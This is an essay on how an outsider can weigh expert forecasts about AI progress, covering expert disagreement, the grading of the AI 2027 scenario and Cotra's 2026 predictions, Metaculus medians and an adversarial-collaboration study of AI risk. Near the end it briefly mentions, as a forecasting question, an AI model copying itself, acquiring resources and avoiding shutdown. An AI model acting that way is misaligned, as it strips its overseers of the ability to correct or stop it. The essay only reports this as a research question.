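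Some of the arguments about AI are simpler than they look. LeCun has argued that language models are bound to fail at long tasks because they produce text one piece at a time and may go wrong at each step. If the chance of an error at each step is *e*, the chance of getting through *n* steps without one is

(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 0.1% per step, a model would get through 1,000 steps 37% of the time and through 10,000 steps almost never. The arithmetic is right, but the argument assumes that the model can't notice and correct its mistakes. AI agents now test and fix their own work, and METR has measured them completing much longer tasks than they could in 2022. An outsider can see from this that the simple version of the argument fails. LeCun's other main argument, that learning from text gives a system a poor grasp of the physical world, fits the slow progress of robots better.

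Counting experts is less useful than it seems. Suppose each laureate has a 60% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, independently of the others. When two disagree with the third, the two are right 60% of the time, which is no better than asking any one of them. The laureates' views may also not be independent. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose disciples believe whatever he says. Their agreement adds no evidence, because they would have agreed whether he was right or wrong. Hinton and Bengio have worked on the same ideas and talked to the same people for decades, though neither is the other's disciple.

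Surveys involve more people but can have a similar weakness. Fisher and Severini examined the polls behind Nick Bostrom's influential 2014 book *Superintelligence* and found that about 68% of respondents came from conferences run by the polls' designers. Anyone who attends a conference about human-level AI probably already takes the idea seriously.

Credentials can't separate people who share the same award, and DellaVigna and Pope's experts were wrong about which of their colleagues would forecast well.

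All three laureates have something at stake. LeCun worked for Meta for twelve years, then left to start a company based on his alternative to language models. Bengio runs a nonprofit that is developing what he hopes will be safer AI. Hinton has the least obvious financial interest, since he left Google in 2023 and has warned about the technology that made him famous. But he has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and described himself as "mildly depressed". That is an unusually frank admission of bias, so an outsider can reasonably discount his gloom a little.

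Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence, because anybody may later be able to check a claim that only specialists can understand today. A novice can't follow an astronomer's calculation of the next eclipse, but can see whether the eclipse happens when predicted. The laureates' forecasts about human-level AI can't yet be checked this way, and their older forecasts are too few to establish a track record. For now, Goldman's criteria help an outsider reject particular arguments more than they help her choose a laureate to follow.

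### Following a field without practicing it

Some people understand AI without building it. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans use the term "interactional expertise" for the ability to discuss a specialty fluently with the people who practice it, without being able to do the work. People acquire it by talking with specialists over a long period. A good science journalist may have some, and so may a manager who has run a laboratory for years without doing experiments.

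The sociologist Harry Collins tested his own knowledge of gravitational-wave physics. He had spent decades among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, but he had never done that research himself. He and a gravitational-wave physicist separately answered the same technical questions, and nine other physicists in the field read both sets of answers. Seven couldn't tell which set was the physicist's, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

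Talking with specialists teaches things that reading alone does not, such as which papers they take seriously and which disputes they consider closed. Collins's standard example of what can go wrong is Thabo Mbeki, the South African president who read online that the HIV drug AZT was dangerously toxic. Some scientific papers appeared to support this, but specialists no longer gave them any weight. Someone who learns about AI only by reading can make the same mistake with a paper that supposedly proves language models can't reason, or one that supposedly proves they already think like people.

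Someone with interactional expertise can therefore help an outsider with Goldman's first source of evidence, the experts' arguments, by explaining what LeCun means by a "world model" and whether other researchers have answered his objection. But people who learn a field through conversation also learn the assumptions of the people they talk to. Two fluent journalists may expect quite different futures if one spends every week with staff at Anthropic and the other with university skeptics. Being fluent in a field also doesn't make someone good at forecasting it. An outsider should ask whom an adviser talks to and prefer one who can state each side's case in words that side would accept.

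### When the dispute is about history

Fisher and Severini argue that much of the disagreement about AI's future isn't technical. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who don't. In each camp, the "strong" members are much surer than the "weak" ones. Strong transformationalists treat the change as inevitable, while weak ones consider it likely. Strong skeptics doubt that anyone can usefully predict technology over the long term, while weak ones make such predictions but expect slower growth.

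Both camps, they say, rely on answers to three questions that science can't settle: whether a machine can be intelligent and whether we could recognize it if it were, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and whether innovation will speed up, continue steadily or stall. The third depends on whether new ideas come faster than new bottlenecks, and someone can know how to train a neural network without knowing that.

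The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis have long disagreed about whether technological progress will keep accelerating. Kurzweil thinks it will, because a new technology takes over as each old one levels off. Modis thinks that growth under competition always levels off, following an S-curve. Early data can't show who is right, because the two kinds of growth look similar at first. Exponential growth that starts at 1% of the S-curve's ceiling and doubles four times reaches 16% of it, while the S-curve reaches about 14% in the same time. The curves separate clearly only later, when it may be too late to prepare.

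Neither side's curves have been reliable. In 2005, Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected use to level off at around 72%, but in the United States it has passed 90%. A century earlier, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Fisher and Severini conclude that debates about AI need more political theorists and philosophers, including philosophers of history and technology. They are right that a computer scientist has no special authority on how technologies spread. Hinton's radiology forecast went wrong on that kind of question. But they overstate how many questions evidence can't settle. Whether a machine is "really" intelligent matters little to a forecast of transformative AI, which depends on what the machine does to the economy. People can also measure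 whether AI research is speeding up, though not yet well.

These scholars also wouldn't necessarily forecast better. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that expertise in a field didn't improve accuracy, and nobody has shown that philosophers of technology are an exception. Their most useful contribution may be historical comparisons, such as how long factories took to adopt electric power, which forecasters can use as starting points.

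### The case for deferring to experts

Despite their errors, experts have forecast better than non-experts in several comparisons. In the German study, the professors' forecasts beat the public's in all three groups, and in the 2022 tournament on existential risks both experts and superforecasters did far better than educated members of the public. Even Tetlock's experts, who barely beat chance, did better than undergraduates. An outsider who defers to no one is relying on her own judgment, and people like her did worst in these comparisons.

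Tetlock's results also make experts look worse than they are. In *Tackling Tetlock* (Econlib, 2005), the economist Bryan Caplan pointed out that Tetlock left out questions that experts would have found too easy. Those are the questions on which experts in a field agree with each other but outsiders often disagree with them. Tetlock's study therefore shows that experts are overconfident about controversial questions, not that they are wrong about what they consider settled. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), the study also wasn't designed to bring out the experts' best performance.

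Experts have knowledge that is hard to get any other way. AI researchers see failures that are never published, and they know which impressive results took months of careful preparation. In the 2022 tournament, the AI specialists underestimated AI progress by less than the superforecasters did.

DellaVigna and Pope's results also support deferring to experts as a group. The experts' average forecast was very good, and they were much better than online workers at predicting how much effort people would make. The workers were just as good at ranking the conditions from least to most effective, but their estimates were all too low. If something similar is true of AI, an outsider might guess fairly well which jobs AI will affect first, but still need experts to estimate whether that is two or twenty years away.

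Deferring to a group has limits. The German professors all erred in the same direction, as AI researchers have mostly done in predicting benchmark scores. The group must also have the right expertise. AI researchers are better placed to judge what systems will be able to do, and economists to judge how that would affect growth, though neither group has a long record on such unusual questions. When rewording a question shifts the answers by decades, as it did with AI researchers' dates, the average mostly reflects the wording.

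When researchers broadly agree, an outsider should accept their view unless she has a specific reason to doubt it. When they disagree, she should give some weight to each side. If she has time to consult only a few people, five competent researchers from different organizations would probably help her more than one prizewinner.

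## How published forecasts have fared and what would tell them apart

Some forecasters have published many dated predictions about AI, and enough have come due for outsiders to start grading them. Several bold forecasts for 2025 failed. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year, which *2025 in AI predictions* grades as mostly false. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, but OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof less than nine months after the deadline. A forecast that misses the year can still be closer than one that put the event decades away.

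### How AI 2027 gets a single grade

AI 2027 is a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In it, a fictional company automates programming in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that this timing was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing. Lifland expected automated programming around 2030, so the scenario was not the whole team's best guess.

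AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the AI 2027 scenario with what happened by estimating a "pace of progress". The pace is 100% if a measure moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 50% if it moved half as fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated it for 15 predictions, 7 of which were about computing power.

The 15 predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought that counting them all equally gave computing power too much weight, so they averaged the predictions within each category and then combined the categories. This gave 58% to 66%, which they summarized as roughly 65%. Their preference for the lower figure is sensible, because the main uncertainty is how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power. But the 65% depends on their averaging method, and the 84% median is also a reasonable average.

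The accuracy of individual predictions varied much more. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion that AI 2027 predicted. AI 2027 also predicted that scores on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. Scores rose 2.5 points instead of 13, about a fifth of the predicted pace. Flaws in the benchmark may explain part of this miss, because OpenAI's later audit implied that a system that solved every problem correctly might score only 84%.

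How accurate the group's forecast of time horizons was depends on which version you check. Progress was at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model behind the scenario, but at 66% of the pace in the group's published graph, which contained an error.

AI 2027 came out 21 months before January 2027, when the final phase of its scenario begins. At 65% of the scenario's pace, 21 months of progress take about 32 months, which moves the start of that phase to December 2027 and its end to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down. Allowing for that slowdown moves the final phase to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

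In August 2026 the group graded the scenario again. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace at 70% to 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% for his own forecast. Part of the increase may have come from a change in the list of predictions. According to the update, the group had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the large miss on SWE-bench. Among the remaining predictions, the scenario's worst error was about how much the public cared about AI. The scenario also had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which had not happened.

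### The part that lagged, and then didn't

An average pace can mislead because some predictions matter much more than others. AI 2027 reaches superintelligence so quickly because AI speeds up AI research. In the February grading, this speed-up was progressing at only about 17% of the predicted pace. If AI gave little help with research, revenue and data centers could stay on schedule for years without producing the scenario's ending.

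AI Futures Project replied that the low grade mostly came from a mistaken starting point. When the group wrote AI 2027, METR had not yet published its trial in which AI slowed programmers down, so the group overestimated how much AI was already helping. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI makes research 20% faster and predicts 30% within a year, but the true figures are 12% and 22%. The gain was 10 points, as predicted, but measured from the mistaken 20% it looks like 2 points, a fifth of the predicted pace. The research speed-up was behind schedule, but it was growing faster than a fifth of the expected rate.

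Cotra's 2020 forecast, based on the brain's processing power, shows how much one quantity can matter. A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes a review that found Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%. She had said she was least sure about this part of the forecast. Algorithms take about 26 years to become a thousand times more efficient at 30% a year, but only a little over six at 200%.

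In November 2026, new evidence reversed the earlier view of research speed-up. It came from METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic, which used internal data and staff interviews. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports the main figures. A combined score on many tests, most of them easy to check, rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterward. The second rate is 1.9 times the first, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the tests' difficulty, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

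METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. Overall progress was 1.9 times as fast, and 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. They estimated that this was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

The scenario's own figure of 1.9 for the end of 2026 was for software research alone, so it doesn't contradict this. Overall progress also comes from adding computing power. If software research and added computing power each normally contributed half, software research would have to go 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to go 1.7 times as fast.

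The 80% is a guess, and the estimate depends heavily on it. If AI were responsible for only 40% of the extra speed, the 1.7 would fall to about 1.4. METR also judged that growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration, but left the supporting evidence out of its public report. The result surprised even Kokotajlo, whose model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration this large by November, so forecasters should question the measurement as well as the model.

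The group nevertheless changed its forecasts sharply. It had already moved its dates earlier twice that year, after moving them later during 2025. Kokotajlo (2026) reported the first change in April. The table gives the median dates for an "automated coder", a milestone reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
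|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

By November, all the forecasters in the group thought that the "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This is a more demanding milestone, at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

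The commentator Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also asked why forecasters had needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their progress. The question is fair, but outsiders had good reason to wait for someone other than the companies to look at the data.

### Cotra's predictions for 2026

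In January 2026 Cotra published predictions for the end of that year in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, and graded her predictions for 2025. She had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and far too pessimistic about revenue, expecting AI companies' revenue to triple when it grew almost sevenfold. Other forecasters made the same two errors for 2025.

For 2026 she chose ten tasks that AI couldn't yet do. She gave each of the five easier ones about an 80% chance of being within AI's ability by the end of December, and each of the five harder ones about 20%. In August, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gave their status:

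| Easier task (80%) | Status in August | Harder task (20%) | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Met | Match a top player at the card game *Slay the Spire 2* | Not met |
| Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Not met, and far off |
| Make a coherent four-minute video | Not met, but on track | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not met |
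| Make a simple visual novel with two hours of play | Probably met | Make a much better or longer game | Not met |
| Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | Met | Write a paper that a top mathematics or theory journal could publish | Ambiguous |

Cotra judged that AI was reaching these tasks 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, though the number completed was roughly on schedule. She had expected about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December, and by mid-August AI had probably done three of the easier ones and arguably one of the harder ones. Her stronger evidence for faster progress was in mathematics, where AI was well ahead of her expectations.

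Mathematics moved further ahead in the autumn, but the paper-writing prediction is still hard to settle. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic used Claude to shorten its proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A mathematician had chosen the approach, though, and a Lean proof isn't a paper. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts come closer. Cotra was thinking mainly of the mathematics when she made the prediction, while some of her readers doubted that an AI system could explain its results well enough for a journal. If she had made separate predictions about finding the proof and explaining it, the first would probably be settled by now.

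Her numerical predictions also look low. She expected the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to reach 169, and it had reached 167 by September. Her median for the combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December was $110 billion, but OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion in July. Within about a month, her time-horizon forecast looked so low that she raised it.

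She kept her estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026 at 10%. According to Planned Obsolescence (2026), other forecasters told her after she published it that it was a bit high, but the new results made it seem about right again. In August she still didn't think her early successes and misses should automatically raise it, because she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI than the judgment that research requires.

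### What one researcher's revision implies

The Redwood Research author raised the probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%. Odds of 15 to 85 are 0.18, and if we read "a bit below 30%" as 29%, the new odds are 29 to 71, or 0.41. Dividing the new odds by the old gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.3.

The exact figure depends on the definition. A footnote gives 30% for parity, Cotra's weaker threshold, and perhaps 26% for full automation, meaning that losing the humans would slow research by only about 5%. The earlier 15% was also for full automation, so a like-for-like ratio is closer to 2.0.

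This ratio combines several pieces of evidence. Two generations of models had beaten the author's expectations, and AI had completed programming projects that would take people months or years. The gap between time horizons on easily checked programming tasks and on METR's tasks was also 20-fold, when the author had expected about fourfold. But the agents still had poor judgment, which was improving more slowly than their other abilities.

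An outsider can use the ratio without adopting the author's starting probability. If she had put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at 5%, a ratio of 2.3 would raise it to about 11%. But the ratio applies to her only if the same results would have surprised her as much as they surprised the author. If she had already expected AI to complete such projects, her ratio would be closer to 1.

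### Why Metaculus moved the other way

While this researcher was becoming more confident in early dates, the median forecasts on Metaculus moved slightly later. In late October 2025, they were October 2027 for "weakly general" AI and June 2033 for the stronger version. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) reports that in February 2026 they were February 2028 and July 2033. Both medians moved earlier later in 2026.

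One reason is that the questions differ. The stronger Metaculus question requires a system that can assemble a model car, so slow progress in robotics can delay its resolution even if AI takes over programming. The Redwood researcher was forecasting the automation of research, which doesn't need robots.

A forecaster's median date for AGI can also move later while the chance she gives to early arrival goes up. Suppose she gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and another 35% between then and mid-2033, which makes mid-2033 her median. After seeing new results in programming, she thinks early arrival is more likely and raises the 15% to 29%. But after disappointing progress in robotics, she also thinks that if AGI doesn't come early, it may take much longer, so she lowers the 35% to 18%. Her total by mid-2033 is now 47%, so her median falls after that date.

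Forecasters also start with different expectations, so a new model that is better than one person expected and worse than another did can move their forecasts in opposite directions. As months pass without AGI, the median date tends to drift later unless signs of faster progress offset the drift.

### Three views of what comes next

By late 2026, AI Futures expected AI to take over AI research in 2027 and most other intellectual work soon after. This view is the easiest of the three to grade because its dates are early.

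Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as normal technology" is mainly a forecast that organizations will adopt AI slowly, not a forecast of what AI systems will be able to do. Three AI companies had combined revenue of $30.5 billion a year in December 2025, and two of them had reached $100 billion by July, which is some evidence that at least part of adoption is faster than the paper suggests. But much of that revenue could come from a few kinds of work, such as programming, where Narayanan and Kapoor already expect quick adoption. Their forecast is hard to refute because it gives no dates, and because slow change in most industries supports it while fast change in one can be treated as an exception.

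The third view is that language models cannot reach human-level ability. LeCun holds this view but expects a different design to succeed, so it doesn't necessarily imply a late date. Other skeptics have made predictions about the fast path. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, which argues that AI 2027 is far off the mark, predicted that AI would still not be "meaningfully self-improving" by the end of 2027. Whether METR's estimate already contradicts this depends on what "meaningfully" means.

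The next table compares what we should expect by the end of 2030 under each of the three views. "Stated" means people who hold the view have said so, and "inferred" means it seems to follow from what they have said. The fast path assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

| Possible observation by 2030 | AI Futures' fast path | AI as normal technology | Language models can't reach human level |
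|---|---|---|---|
| The best systems saturate today's benchmarks | Yes (inferred) | Yes, with much smaller effects on the economy (inferred) | Often, but with failures on unfamiliar problems (inferred) |
| AI researchers alone outperform the best human researchers without AI | Probably in 2027 (stated) | No, because computing power and real-world data limit research (inferred) | No, unless another design replaces language models (inferred) |
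| AI can do all white-collar work | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 (stated) | No, because AI has to learn much of the work inside organizations (inferred) | Language models can't (stated) |
| AI makes serious mistakes on long, unfamiliar jobs | Rarely (inferred) | Less often as developers learn from real use (inferred) | Yes, while it relies on language models (stated) |
| Economic growth in rich countries goes far above past rates | Likely (inferred) | No (inferred) | No, unless another design succeeds (inferred) |

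High benchmark scores would do little to separate these views. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores, but notes that someone can expect the same scores and a much later date because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress toward human-level AI. According to Epoch AI, how well benchmarks measure that progress is a crucial point of disagreement between Lifland and the AI company Mechanize.

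Whether and when AI research is automated would distinguish the fast path from the other two, possibly soon. Suppose "probably in 2027" means a 60% chance, and the other two views each imply 5%. If it happens that year, the likelihood ratio in favor of the fast path is 12. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.42, so an outsider who began at even odds should still give the fast path about a 30% chance. Now suppose the fast path implies a 90% chance of automation by the end of 2030 and the others imply 10%. If automation hasn't happened by then, an outsider who began at even odds should give the fast path a 10% chance.

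The two slower views are harder to tell apart because both expect people to be doing most jobs in 2030. The best evidence would come from companies that have already reorganized their work around AI. If AI works well there but few other companies have reorganized, Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about what is holding AI back. If these companies still need people to catch the same basic mistakes, the limits are more likely in the models.

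### How little near-term evidence may settle

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute studied a similar problem through an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 22 participants had very different views on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a similarly severe collapse) by 2100. The median estimate was 20% among the concerned group, who were all experts in relevant fields, and 0.12% among the skeptics, who were mostly superforecasters.

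The participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organization would conclude that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between the groups by only about one point. Discussion hadn't brought the groups much closer either.

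Answers to such questions may not narrow the gap between the groups, because consistent forecasters don't expect an answer to change their own estimates on average. Suppose both groups give an event a 50% chance. The concerned group would raise its estimate from 20% to 30% if the event happened and lower it to 10% if it didn't, while the skeptics would barely change theirs. The gap would become about 30 points or about 10, so on average it would stay at about 20. The answer can be expected to narrow the gap only if the groups disagree about how likely the event is.

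The two groups expected fairly similar things by 2030. They disagreed more about what would happen over the following decades, and about how much evidence someone needs before believing in a catastrophe that has never happened. Near-term events could do little to resolve either disagreement.

The dispute over dates should be easier to settle, since AI Futures and its critics expect very different things in 2027. But AI Futures' forecasts apply only if nobody deliberately slows development, and the group itself is calling for a pause. If companies or governments slow down and no superhuman AI researcher appears in 2027, outsiders would learn little about whether one could have been built by then.
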